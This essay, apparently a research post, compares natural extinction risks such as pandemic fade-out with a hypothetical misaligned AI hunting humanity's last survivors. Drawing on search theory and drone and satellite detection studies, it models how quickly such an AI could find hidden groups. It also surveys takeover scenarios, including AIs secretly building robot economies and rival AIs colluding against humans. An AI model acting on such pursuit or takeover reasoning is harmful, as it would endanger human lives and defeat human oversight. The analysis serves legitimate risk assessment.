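Once a pathogen has been through a small community, it may have nobody left to infect. The survivors are immune, too few children are born to replace the susceptible people, and the last patient recovers or dies without passing the disease on. The disease can then return only from outside. For this reason, measles and influenza persist only in large populations. In the eighteenth century, Boston went decades between outbreaks of smallpox, whereas London, a much larger city, had cases every year.

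A pandemic becomes more likely to fade out as it kills people. In some simple models, transmission is proportional to host density. If *R*₀ is 5 in such a model, the average patient infects fewer than one other person once more than four fifths of the hosts have died, even if no survivor is immune. McCallum and colleagues explain that below some threshold density, the pathogen disappears before its host does. In a pandemic that kills billions of people, this would happen while humanity was still far from extinction. However, survivors might crowd together in camps or around food stores, where density would stay high.

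McCallum and colleagues give several conditions under which the threshold offers no protection. Another species may carry the pathogen without much harm and keep infecting the vulnerable one. The pathogen may persist in water or soil. With sexually transmitted diseases and those that insects carry, transmission may depend on the proportion of hosts infected rather than on host density. And a population that is already very small may die out by chance.

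Chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease of amphibians, meets the first two of these conditions. It spreads through water, and tadpoles and more tolerant frogs carry it. According to McCallum and colleagues, it has wiped out more than 70 species and endangered about 500, more harm than any other pathogen has done to vertebrates.

Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), in *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment*, found disease listed as a contributing factor in fewer than 4% of 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500, and for fewer than 8% of 2,852 critically endangered species. They describe most of the evidence as anecdotal, so these figures could be too high or too low. McCallum and colleagues think disease is probably undercounted because its signs are easy to miss, and MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*,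 also conclude that its role may have been underestimated.

The best counterexample among mammals comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where both native rat species apparently died out within about a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island* (Wyatt, Campos and colleagues, 2008) linked the extinction to an introduced disease. Museum specimens of the native rats collected after the black rats arrived contained genetic traces of a trypanosome, a single-celled parasite common in black rats, while earlier specimens did not. People on the island at the time also reported widespread sickness among the native rats. Nobody can test how deadly the parasite was to the native rats, but the timing and the genetic evidence make disease a strong candidate for the cause.

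Humans live on every continent and could notice where infections were coming from, whereas the native rats lived on one island alongside another species that kept passing them the parasite. But an animal reservoir would still remove much of the protection that fade-out gives us. If a deadly human disease also circulated among bats, which tolerate many viruses unusually well, it could return to a community long after the last human patient had died.

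### How much the historical record can tell us

Nearly all known pandemics killed a small share of humanity. The 1918 pandemic killed between 1% and 5%. This record is weak evidence that much worse natural pandemics are extremely rare, because communities that a disease destroyed were less likely to leave any account of it. The risk has also changed over time, so future pandemics may be more or less frequent than past ones.

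The second problem also weakens the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derive from our survival as a species. For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups, where many infections would have faded out. Our survival under those conditions is only weak evidence that we would survive a pandemic in a world of large cities and daily flights.

Some of these changes increase the risk and others reduce it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose arguments Williams summarises in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, cited travel, new land use and ageing populations as reasons for concern, and vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance as reasons for optimism. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics in history happened when an old disease reached a population that had never been exposed to it. Because the world is now so connected, a comparable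 disaster would need a new human pathogen.

Frequent travel might even make a global pandemic of a deadly strain less likely, if it has already spread a milder related strain widely and infection with that strain gives partial immunity to the deadly one. *Increased frequency of travel in the presence of cross-immunity* (Thompson et al., 2019) models this scenario.

Most of these doubts concern how often a pandemic becomes a global catastrophe. They matter less for *e*, the chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction, which depends more on isolation, recovery and fade-out. The superforecasters' median estimates, 1% for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen and 0.0018% for extinction, also imply that *e* is low.

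### Evolution without a purpose

Natural selection favours whichever strain of a pathogen causes the most new infections, regardless of whether that helps the pathogen survive in the long term. A strain that kills its host quickly can therefore lose out to a milder one, so there is some truth in the argument that diseases become milder over time. Suppose one strain infects 0.5 people a day for ten days, a total of five, while another infects 0.8 people a day but kills its host after four days, for a total of 3.2. The first will tend to displace the second, even though the second spreads faster while its host is alive.

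If the deadlier strain killed people only after they had stopped being infectious, their deaths would not reduce its spread, and selection would not make it milder. The argument is also weak for diseases that have an animal reservoir or persist in the environment, since the pathogen can continue without any particular human host. And selection takes time, so a newly arrived disease could infect most of the world before milder strains replaced it.

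Travel between communities also affects whether a deadly strain dies out. In an isolated village, a very deadly strain may kill or immunise everyone before it can spread further, but regular travel can carry it elsewhere. NECSI's *Transition to extinction*, a discussion of an evolutionary model from a US complex-systems institute, uses Ebola as an example. The disease had stayed in isolated African villages only because they were isolated, and many people were surprised when it spread through West Africa in 2014. In the model, the transition to extinction is sudden as connectivity increases, so a long run of contained outbreaks would offer little reassurance. The model shows that selection does not guarantee the host's survival, but it does not show how close today's world is to such a transition.

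Pathogens can evolve to evade immunity, but they do so without foresight. Random mutations produce variants, and those that happen to infect more people become more common. This process limits how well a pathogen can adapt to reach the last survivors. A variant that could reach a remote island would have no advantage on the mainland, where nearly all the infections are, unless the same trait also helped it spread there. As the number of patients falls, so does the number of new variants. When a disease has infected everyone it can reach, it stops, even if there are healthy people a few kilometres away.

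## What changes when the threat can observe and respond

Unlike a disease, an AI hunting survivors could find out that it had missed people and try something else. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) draws a similar contrast with a nuclear accident in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas an AI seeking power against people's wishes would try to defeat their attempts to stop it.

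Carlsmith writes about humans losing power, which can happen without anyone being killed. But the contrast also applies to the last survivors of a catastrophe, and how much it matters to them depends on what a pursuer can do that dust and viruses can't.

### The pursuer's loop

A pursuer acts, observes who is still alive, infers why they survived, changes its method and acts again. A blind catastrophe only acts.

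A pathogen evolves, but people it has never reached don't affect how it evolves. An AI pursuing the survivors can learn the most from these people, because its next method has to overcome whatever protected them.

A pursuer can also plan before its first attack. If it knew about a stocked shelter, it could include the shelter in that plan. Good foresight therefore reduces the number of times a pursuer has to observe and respond, which matters because each round also gives the survivors information about what they are facing.

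*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, includes one round of observing and responding. In the passage, which Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a biological attack kills most people within hours, and drones then kill the few who are left, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The drones reach people whom the biological attack could not. The passage covers the drones in half a sentence and does not explain how they find anyone.

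### Why repeating the same blow achieves little

Suppose 1% of the world's 8.3 billion people are sheltered and the rest are exposed, and a blow kills 99.9% of exposed people and 10% of sheltered people. These numbers are invented. "Sheltered" covers anything that protects people from this particular blow, including distance.

The first blow leaves about 83 million people alive. If the pursuer repeats it twice, about 60 million survive. If the pursuer instead switches to a method that kills 90% of sheltered people, and the same share of exposed people as the first blow did, fewer than a million survive the next two blows.

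| | Exposed, same method | Sheltered, same method | Total, same method | Total, new method after first blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.2 billion | 83 million | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| After one blow | 8.2 million | 75 million | 83 million | 83 million |
| After two blows | 8,200 | 67 million | 67 million | 7.5 million |
| After three blows | 8 | 61 million | 61 million | 750,000 |

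The repeats fail because the first blow changes who is left. At the start, 1% of people are sheltered. That rises to 90% among survivors of the first blow and more than 99.9% after the second, so the method would work on almost no one who remains. This also makes the pursuer's inference easier, because it can learn what protected most survivors by examining nearly any one of them.

Reducing today's population to one person would take about ten tenfold reductions. The two repeats together achieve about a seventh of one such reduction, while the two blows with the new method achieve two full reductions.

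The new method need not be deadlier overall. Suppose it kills 90% of people, sheltered or not. If used first, it would leave 830 million people alive, ten times as many as the original method would. But using it twice after the original method would reduce the number of survivors to about 830,000.

In this simple model, repeating the first blow another 92 times would also reduce the sheltered population to below 5,000, compared with five blows of the new method. The real number is probably far higher than 92, because the 10% of sheltered people who died the first time presumably had the worst shelters, so the next identical blow would kill a smaller share.

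The new method has the same problem. If 1% of sheltered people are beyond its reach, about 750,000 people will survive however often it is used, and the pursuer will need a third method. Each new method overcomes one kind of protection but misses people who have another kind.

A second natural catastrophe could, by chance, kill people who survived the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. For example, people with plenty of food might survive the cold of an impact winter but die in a pandemic that struck during it. But the second disaster would have to come soon after the first and happen to threaten the survivors.

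### How separate groups come to share a weakness

Under the model of independent survivor groups, a species with many scattered refuges is very hard to destroy. A pursuer that learns can undermine the independence the model assumes.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups, and a method has a 90% chance of killing each one, independently of the others. The chance that all die is less than one in 10^45. Now suppose they all depend on the same kind of refuge, and a pursuer has a 50% chance of working out from one group how to defeat that kind of refuge everywhere. If it succeeds, each remaining group's chance of escape drops to one in 10,000. Overall, the chance that everyone dies is now about 45%.

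The groups are as far apart as before and still have no contact, but the pursuer's knowledge is now a common cause that can affect them all, much as global darkness was after an impact.

Variety in survival methods helps, as variety in food stores does in an impact winter. If 100 of the 1,000 groups rely on a survival method to which the discovery doesn't apply, and each of those groups keeps its original 10% chance of escape, the chance that everyone dies falls to about one in 82,000.

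The pursuer could study those 100 groups as well, so their survival depends on how many different ways of surviving they have. If there are ten, and overcoming each requires a separate discovery with a 50% chance of success, the pursuer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all ten discoveries. If it can make five independent attempts at each, that chance rises to 73%.

That second figure assumes the survivors do not change while the pursuer experiments. It also assumes the pursuer knows about all ten kinds of refuge, because it cannot make five attempts at a kind it has not noticed.

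### The case that agency is decisive

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Agential Risks* (2016) that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely while neglecting the agents who might use them. Torres imagines a world where a peaceful species has many technologies that could wipe it out, and another where a warlike species has only one. The second world is more likely to destroy itself, though someone who counted only the technologies would call the first more dangerous.

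Torres argues that anyone who deliberately sought human extinction would have to want every other person dead and be willing to die too. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. It doesn't rule out an AI system, which could kill every human and continue to operate. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later proposed combining this approach with Luke Kemp's "Agents of Doom" work on who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe.

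Speed could be another advantage. Torres cites a calculation by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Torres also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, preparing weapons that would emerge around the world at the same moment. The AI would attack only once, so it would make all its choices during the preparation.

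An AI would also need a reason to pursue the last few people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that survivors might build a competing superintelligence, and that killing them would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. This is a strong reason to pursue a group of engineers with working computers, but a much weaker one to pursue a few hundred people living by fishing. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports this reply from forecasters, who argue that an AI might ignore remote populations as long as they did not start to rebuild civilisation.

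AISafety.info says that a superintelligence would keep pushing the world towards its preferred state and would systematically overcome obstacles, including any posed by people. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online resources for their book. It describes the most likely outcome as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. Agency is decisive in this account because the AI never stops pursuing its goal, but that goal may have nothing to do with survivors. This makes it a weaker argument that searching for them matters than it might first appear.

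A pursuer might not have to search if it already controlled the survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems win a global war with the help of human allies. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule while the AIs secretly build a robot economy that can run without humans. The AIs then use the living world, including people, as raw material. Most of these victims would not be hiding, because they would not know they were in danger.

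None of these arguments and stories tests whether a real system could carry out the whole loop. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a related complaint, that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The two-type example has the same limit. It shows that changing method is very valuable to a pursuer, but it assumes that the pursuer has a better method available.

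### What intelligence does not supply

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that superhuman intelligence alone does not establish an existential danger. They distinguish such intelligence from agency, resources (such as computation, data, money, tools, infrastructure and help from people or other systems), authority and coordination. Several of these limit particular steps of the loop.

A more intelligent pursuer can infer more from the same satellite image or supply record, but it cannot deduce the location of a group that has left no trace in any data it can examine. It may infer that such groups probably exist without knowing where any of them are.

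A pursuer needs machines to act. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an external service can carry out an operation that a model could otherwise only describe. A pursuer that understands exactly why a distant group survived, but has nothing that can travel there, is in much the same position as a pathogen that no traveller carries.

Those machines also need energy and repairs, which Sienicki and Sienicki do not list separately. A catastrophe that kills most people may also stop the power stations and factories the AI depends on, which could make it harder for the AI to reach the survivors. *Modelling the Threat from AI* contrasts AI systems with living organisms, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves. Bacteria and insects do this with very little intelligence, but even a highly intelligent AI would eventually break down if it could not do the same.

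Faster analysis helps the pursuer less when the other steps are slow. Suppose one turn of the loop takes six months, with one spent on analysis and five on moving machines and looking for people. If analysis became instantaneous, each turn would still take five months, though the pursuer might choose better methods and so need fewer turns.

Coordinated systems can do more together than any one of them could alone, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems sharing models or data may make correlated errors. If 1,000 search machines run the same software and it mistakes a certain kind of dwelling for rock, all 1,000 will miss the people inside. Sending the machines back would help no more than repeating the blow did in the earlier example.

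Authority is probably the least important of the four once most people are dead, because there may be nobody left to refuse an AI permission to act. Needing permission is a serious obstacle while institutions are still working.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not say that every dangerous AI must have all of these things. They refute the inference from high intelligence to extinction, but leave open what an AI with extensive resources could do. An AI that had already caused a global catastrophe would presumably have some resources, though they might not be the ones it needed next. Skill at hacking or persuasion could be crucial in defeating governments but of little use against people with no computers and no contact with outsiders.

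### Rival AIs

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that *AI 2027* lets the leading AI gain enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and modest improvements to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce *R*₀ about 18-fold, bringing it to around 1 or below even for measles. These are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone has the equipment.

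Buterin's argument can hold even if defenders would not win outright, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail. Suppose its current position is worth 100 to it, complete success would be worth 110, and failure would leave it with nothing. It would gain on average from attacking only if its chance of success were above about 91%.

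This kind of deterrence mostly makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. It lowers *e*, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, much less, because an AI that has already attacked can no longer keep its old position by holding back. At that point, a rival protects survivors only if it is still functioning and willing to defend them.

Buterin lists three conditions for the defences to work. The leading AI must not control local security forces, must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. All three would be harder to meet after most people had died, unless the defence systems could run without people.

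*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) concedes that a rival, aligned AI could foil any particular strategy, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But Kokotajlo expects power to be too concentrated by then, and fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, perhaps because the leading AI would think of a strategy that its rival had not. Kokotajlo would be more reassured if several companies were within three months of the lead and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but doubts this will happen because making an AI safe would probably set a company back by more than three months.

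Tom Davidson replies in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that a six-month delay seems manageable when physical infrastructure takes years to build. Slow machinery limits the pursuer's loop in the same way. His argument seems right for a contest over factories but is less convincing for software, where an attacker with a short lead might disable its rival before either had built much.

More rival AIs help only if they do not all fail together. If each of three leading AIs had an independent 20% chance of being aligned, there would be a 49% chance that at least one was aligned. Abram Demski notes in the same discussion that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. In the extreme case where either all three AIs are aligned or none is, the chance stays at 20%.

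Lukas Finnveden thinks rival misaligned AIs would probably be able to coordinate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests that one of them might get a better deal by siding with humans, but Thane Ruthenis objects that people would have no way to enforce the deal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned American AI merges its operations with a Chinese one, while a competing American AI gathers evidence against it.

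Rivals could also destroy the pursuing AI without intending to help the survivors. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario from Marine Corps University Press, an American and a Chinese AI destroy each other in 2030. Nearly all advanced technology stops working within hours, which returns humanity to seventeenth-century technology. Many people would presumably starve, since farming at that time fed only a small fraction of today's population, but no AI would be left to look for the rest.

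## How hard it is to find everyone

If a pursuing AI did keep running, it would first have to find people. The mathematics of searching comes from the Second World War. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) credits Bernard Koopman and his colleagues, who advised the US Navy on hunting submarines and had many of the basic concepts by the spring of 1942. The 1946 report setting out the theory was confidential, but three public papers later covered similar material, the last of them Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957). Rescue services now use the theory to look for lost hikers and people adrift at sea.

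*Speed, slope, and synchrony*, a study of how search teams move, explains that rescue planners estimate the chance of finding someone by multiplying the probability that the person is in the search area by the probability that searchers would detect the person there. A pursuer that searched the whole world could be sure the person was in the search area, so its chance of success would depend only on detection.

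### The random-search formula

For searchers that move about at random, Koopman's formula gives the chance *P* of detecting a target somewhere in a known area:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*nWvt*/*A*)

Here *n* is the number of searchers, *v* their speed, *t* the time they spend searching and *A* the area. *W* is the sweep width, the effective width of the strip in which a moving searcher detects its target. A searcher has a sweep width of 1 km if it detects everything within 500 metres on either side, or half the targets within 1 km on either side, and nothing beyond. In general, *W* is the area under a curve of detection probability against distance from the searcher's track.

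The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula from the total distance travelled, *L*, which is *nvt* for *n* searchers. It divides this path into *k* short pieces, each of which sweeps an area of *WL*/*k*. If the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in *A*, each piece has a 1 − *WL*/(*kA*) chance of missing it. If the pieces are placed independently of one another, the chance that they all miss is that number raised to the power *k*, which approaches exp(−*WL*/*A*) as *k* grows. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives the formula.

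The ratio *WL*/*A* is the coverage. At a coverage of 1, the searchers have swept an area as large as the whole region, but they have gone over some ground twice and some not at all, so they find only 63% of targets.

Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, points out that the derivation of Koopman's formula wrongly treats even very short pieces of a searcher's path as independent, when a real searcher starts each piece where the last one ended. In Shubert's model of a searcher wandering continuously along a line, the average time to detection grows roughly with the square of the line's length, rather than in proportion to it as in Koopman's formula, because the searcher wastes a lot of time on ground it has just covered. The formula should fit thousands of searchers scattered over the world better than a single one.

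### Why the best-hidden groups set the time

If 10,000 machines searched the world's 149 million km² of land, each with a sweep width of 1 km and a speed of 50 km/h, together they would sweep 500,000 km² an hour. These numbers are invented, and very generous by the standards of present equipment. One full coverage would take 298 hours, or about 12 days, and miss 37% of survivor groups. Each further coverage would miss 37% of the groups that remained. If there were 10,000 groups at the start, the expected number left would fall to one after ln(10,000) = 9.2 coverages, or about 114 days.

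This search would take only about 50% longer with 100 times as many groups, because search time grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Detectability matters far more. If 100 of the 10,000 groups are 100 times harder to detect, the machines' sweep width for those groups is only 10 metres. One coverage then takes 3.4 years, and finding all but one of the 100 takes about 16 years. After 114 days, about one ordinary group and about 91 of the harder-to-detect groups remain.

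| Groups at the start | Sweep width | One coverage | One group expected to remain | 99% chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 1 km | 12 days | 114 days | 172 days |
| 1,000,000 ordinary | 1 km | 12 days | 172 days | 229 days |
| 100 hard to detect | 10 m | 3.4 years | 16 years | 31 years |

The last column is the relevant one for extinction. When the expected number of surviving groups is one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives.

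A pursuer would presumably not search at random. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the random-search formula as the minimum an organised search should achieve, provided no systematic error distorts the pattern. Machines flying evenly spaced parallel tracks, with certain detection inside each strip, would find every ordinary group in 12 days instead of 114. But organisation helps much less when each pass is likely to miss. With a sensor that has a 25% chance of detection across a wide strip, parallel tracks find 68% of targets at a coverage of 1, only slightly more than the 63% found by random search.

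The search time therefore depends on why the 100 groups are hard to detect. If the machines detect them reliably but only within five metres, a perfectly organised search takes 3.4 years. If the machines search the usual 1 km strip but have only a 1% chance of detecting each group on each pass, they need about 458 sweeps of the land, which again takes nearly 16 years.

Knowing where to look could save the pursuer more time than flying in straight lines. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), which concerns the missing airliner MH370, describes Koopman's result on planning a search in stages. If the searcher updates its estimate of the target's location after each failure and next searches the places that now look best, its overall chance of success is as high as if it had planned the whole effort at the start. If the pursuer could work out that the 100 hard groups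 must be in a particular 1% of the land, the search would take 57 days instead of 16 years.

A hundred times as many machines would have the same effect, if the pursuer could build and power a million of them. But the search would be harder if it included the oceans, which would make the area about 3.4 times as large, or if survivors knew about it and could respond. A group that the sensors cannot detect has a sweep width of zero, so no amount of searching would find it.

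### Detecting people from the air

Sweep width depends on the target and the surroundings as well as the sensor. The U.S. Coast Guard notes that it is larger in clear air than in haze, and larger over smooth, open terrain than over rough forest. Detection underwater usually gets harder with depth.

A hundredfold difference in detectability is plausible. *Developing an efficient protocol for monitoring eagle fatalities at wind energy facilities* reports trials in which searchers on the ground found 790 of 1,040 decoy carcasses. At one pair of wind farms, they found 96 of 98 decoys in easy conditions in 2014 but only 2 of 40 in difficult conditions in 2015. Under the random-search formula, those results correspond to coverages of 3.9 and 0.05. If the search effort was similar, the decoys in difficult conditions were about 76 times harder to detect, though this estimate is rough because searchers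 found only two of them.

How often drones detect people varies in a similar way. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed people from several heights and checked whether software ranked them among the 16 most person-like spots in each frame. From 117 metres up, the best setup ranked someone walking in red clothes that highly in 92% of frames. For someone keeping still in earth-toned clothes, filmed from 60 metres or higher, the figure was between 0 and 7.5%. With a bright vest, it reached as much as 100% at 90 metres. The footage covers one site and one or two people, and their pose and cover changed along with the height, so the results don't show how much each factor mattered.

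Detection rates also need to be judged alongside false alarms. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector to raise 0.5 false alarms per image, then tested it on mountain-rescue photographs from places it had not seen. It found 45% of the people and raised 0.86 false alarms per image. When a larger model rechecked the 16 best candidates in each image, the share of people found rose to 54% and false alarms fell to 0.64 per image. At two images a second, that rate would produce about 77 false alarms a minute from one drone and 770,000 from 10,000 drones, although the same rock may be flagged many times. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) also reports confident detections of people in forest images with nobody in them, some triggered by small objects on the ground.

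The best result for finding people under trees comes from earlier work by Schedl and colleagues, which Venkat and Anjali summarise. A drone combined thermal images from many points along its path, which suppressed the leaves and left the warm bodies visible. It found 38 of 42 hidden people and raised one false alert. The people had to stay still and be warmer than their surroundings. The drone flew 35 metres up at 1 metre per second and took eight flights to cover about 6 hectares. The world's land area is about 2.5 billion times larger. Even if only a tenth of the land needed this method, 10,000 drones would each have to make about 200,000 flights to cover it once.

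Software for spotting people in drone images has done worse in a real search than in tests. Manzini and Murphy (2023, *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*) used two models to analyse 18,759 images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker lost in Japan. The tree cover was so dense that drone teams started flying below the treetops. One of the models had found 84% of the people in a standard test set, but in the search images it missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. Neither model produced a useful lead.

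After police in Germany failed to find a murder suspect in a large forest, a research aircraft photographed the forest. Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026) report in *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* that dense vegetation made automated analysis ineffective, so they asked the public to help examine the pictures. When they later tested automatic detectors of unusual objects on the same images, fewer than one in 28 detections was correct.

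Darkness is even worse for ordinary cameras. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) ran three detectors on rescue photographs edited to simulate bad conditions. On one set of images, rain reduced the number of people the detectors found by at most 11% compared with clear weather. Thick smoke and thick dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust. At a light level like dim dusk, none of the three found anyone. In 300 real night photographs, they found 2 of 759 people.

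Thermal cameras work in the dark, but on a hot day the ground can be as warm as a person. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*, tested detectors on images from real rescue missions and exercises, in which people were typically about 10 pixels tall. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding people and penalises false alarms, the best model scored 0.55, and the best one trained on older image collections scored 0.31. *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery* also describes how detectors lose accuracy on images unlike those they were trained on.

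Ten human volunteers, half of them with no experience of thermal images, all did better than Büttner and colleagues' best model. They had ten seconds per image, while the model took about three milliseconds. The images evidently contain information that these small, fast models don't use, so a much more capable AI could probably find more people in the same pictures, though it could not see anyone completely hidden by leaves or rock.

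Some people would be much easier to find because they carry a transmitter. *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) describes a trial in which a drone searched 40,000 m² of dense forest for someone with a phone. The drone picked up the phone's automatic attempt to rejoin a known network after 115 seconds and had located the person after 224 seconds. This was a single trial over a small area, but it took place in the kind of foliage that blocks a camera's view.

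### Searching from orbit

Satellites cover ground much faster than drones but capture less detail. In *AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest numbers* (2025), Duporge, Wu and colleagues counted wildebeest over more than 4,000 km² of the Serengeti and the Masai Mara in each of two years. For 2023, their better model found 84% of the animals in its test data, and 83% of its detections were correct. The same model's figures for 2022 were 74% and 72%.

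These rates are good enough for a count because the two kinds of error largely cancel out. The 2023 model counted 502,917 animals. If its test performance held across the whole survey, about 84,000 of those detections were not wildebeest, and it missed about 81,000 real ones, far too many for a search that has to find every animal.

The survey also had easy conditions. *Deep learning enables satellite-based monitoring of large populations of terrestrial mammals*, which introduced the method, limits it to wildebeest-like animals in open landscapes. Each wildebeest took up 6 to 12 pixels. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels 30 cm across, so a person standing in the open would fill only about two. Even so, the models could not tell wildebeest from zebras, trees may have hidden some animals, and cloud made it hard to schedule the images. The journal's correction to the study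 (2025) adds that the count includes only animals visible in the surveyed area when the satellite passed and does not estimate how many were elsewhere.

For remote settlements, it makes more sense to look for what people build than for the people themselves. In *A Sentinel-1 SAR imagery dataset for airstrips detection and segmentation*, Gomes, Stabile and colleagues (2026) assembled satellite radar images of airstrips in the Brazilian Amazon, where persistent cloud often blocks ordinary cameras. Radar can image the ground through cloud, but an airstrip is an unusually large and distinctive sign of human presence, so finding airstrips would not show that a satellite could find a small settlement without one.

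### Knowing that nobody is left

A pursuer that stops finding people might have found everyone, or it might be missing the ones who remain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani write that rescuers face this problem too, because an image in which the software has missed everyone looks the same as an image of empty ground.

Bayes' theorem shows how much an empty sweep proves. Say there is an even chance that one group is still alive, and that a sweep would detect it with probability *d*. After *k* empty sweeps, the chance that the group is there is

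(1 − *d*)^*k* / (1 + (1 − *d*)^*k*)

If *d* is 0.5, ten empty sweeps reduce the chance to 0.1%. If *d* is 0.05, ten empty sweeps reduce it only to 37%, and it takes 135 to reach 0.1%. Both values are plausible. At the thermal forest flights' rate of 38 in 42, three empty sweeps would be enough to reach 0.1%. Venkat and Anjali measured a range that includes 0.05 for a still person in dull clothing, but their rate is per frame, and a sweep may include many frames.

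The calculation assumes that each sweep is an independent chance to detect the group, but a roof that hides people from one sweep will probably hide them from the next. Suppose *d* is 0.5 for most groups, but the remaining group, if there is one, has a 10% chance of being undetectable by these sensors. The probability that it exists then never falls below about 9%, however many sweeps find nothing. Only a different kind of sensor could reduce the probability further.

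The pursuer also has to know *d*. Searchers usually measure it by planting targets, as with the decoy carcasses. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) used the detection rate from an initial experiment to predict how a later search would progress, and the software's detections followed the predicted trend. Teams that use dogs to find the eggs of the spotted lanternfly, an invasive insect, train and test them on dead egg masses for the same reason. But *Range of detection and naturalistic search performance for spotted lanternfly* notes that missed targets are difficult to verify in the field. A pursuer could plant decoys too, but it would need to know how the best-hidden people were hiding to measure how well it detects them.

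The AI's past finds would be a biased guide to how many groups remain, because the groups it has found are mostly the easy ones. In the example with 10,000 machines, it finds about 800 groups a day at first, but only about one a week by day 114. If it looked only at this decline, it might conclude that it had almost finished when about 92 groups were still alive.

A more careful pursuer would keep tracking the rate of finds. The rate would level off at about one every two weeks, whereas if all the groups were equally easy to detect, it would keep falling by 63% every 12 days and finds would soon stop. From this, the pursuer could infer that a second kind of group existed that was harder to detect, and could roughly estimate how many there were. The record of finds would contain no sign of groups that the sensors could not detect at all.

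## How survivors could avoid being found

A search plan that works against people who stay put may fail against people who move. Mathematicians model hiding and searching as a search game, in which a searcher tries to minimise the time to capture and a hider tries to maximise it. Both usually do best by choosing at random among several plans, because an opponent could exploit a predictable one. The value of the game is the average capture time when both sides play as well as possible.

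### The princess and the monster

Rufus Isaacs posed the best-known search game in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. In it, a monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room whose shape they both know. The monster catches the princess when they come within a small distance *r* of each other. The monster moves at a known speed, and the princess can move however she likes.

Shmuel Gal solved the game in 1979. Gal (2013) explains in *Search Games: A Review* that the solution depends on whether the hider moves. If the princess stays still, the monster can plan a closed route that passes within *r* of every point in the room. The route sweeps a strip 2*r* wide, so in a room of area *A* it is about *A*/2*r* long and, at a speed of 1, takes that long to complete. The monster tosses a coin to choose its direction. If it would reach her after a tenth of the route in one direction, it would reach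 her after nine tenths in the other, so wherever she is, it takes half the route on average, or about *A*/4*r*. She can stop it from finding her sooner on average by picking her hiding place at random.

If the princess moves well, the value doubles to *A*/2*r*. Her best strategy is to go to a random place, wait there for a time that is neither too short nor too long, and then go to another random place. The monster's best strategy is to divide the room into many narrow rectangles, search one at random for some time, and then move to another.

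Koopman's random-search formula gives the same average time, *A*/2*r*, for a searcher with a sweep width of 2*r* and a speed of 1. So the best possible searcher takes about as long as one that wanders at random to find a hider who moves well, and about half as long to find one who stays still.

Moving can help survivors evade a systematic search. Suppose a pursuer searches ten valleys in a random order, one a month, without repeating any. A group that stays in one valley will be found within ten months, but a group that spends each month in a different valley has a 37% chance of never being in the valley being searched. That is also the chance of evading a random search with enough total effort to cover the whole area once.

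Efron (1963), in *Optimum Evasion Versus Systematic Search*, proved that an evader should never return to an earlier hiding place if the pursuer never searches the same place twice. If survivors spent March in a valley and nobody came, the pursuer did not search that valley in March, so it is more likely than other hiding places to be still unsearched.

### Finding every group

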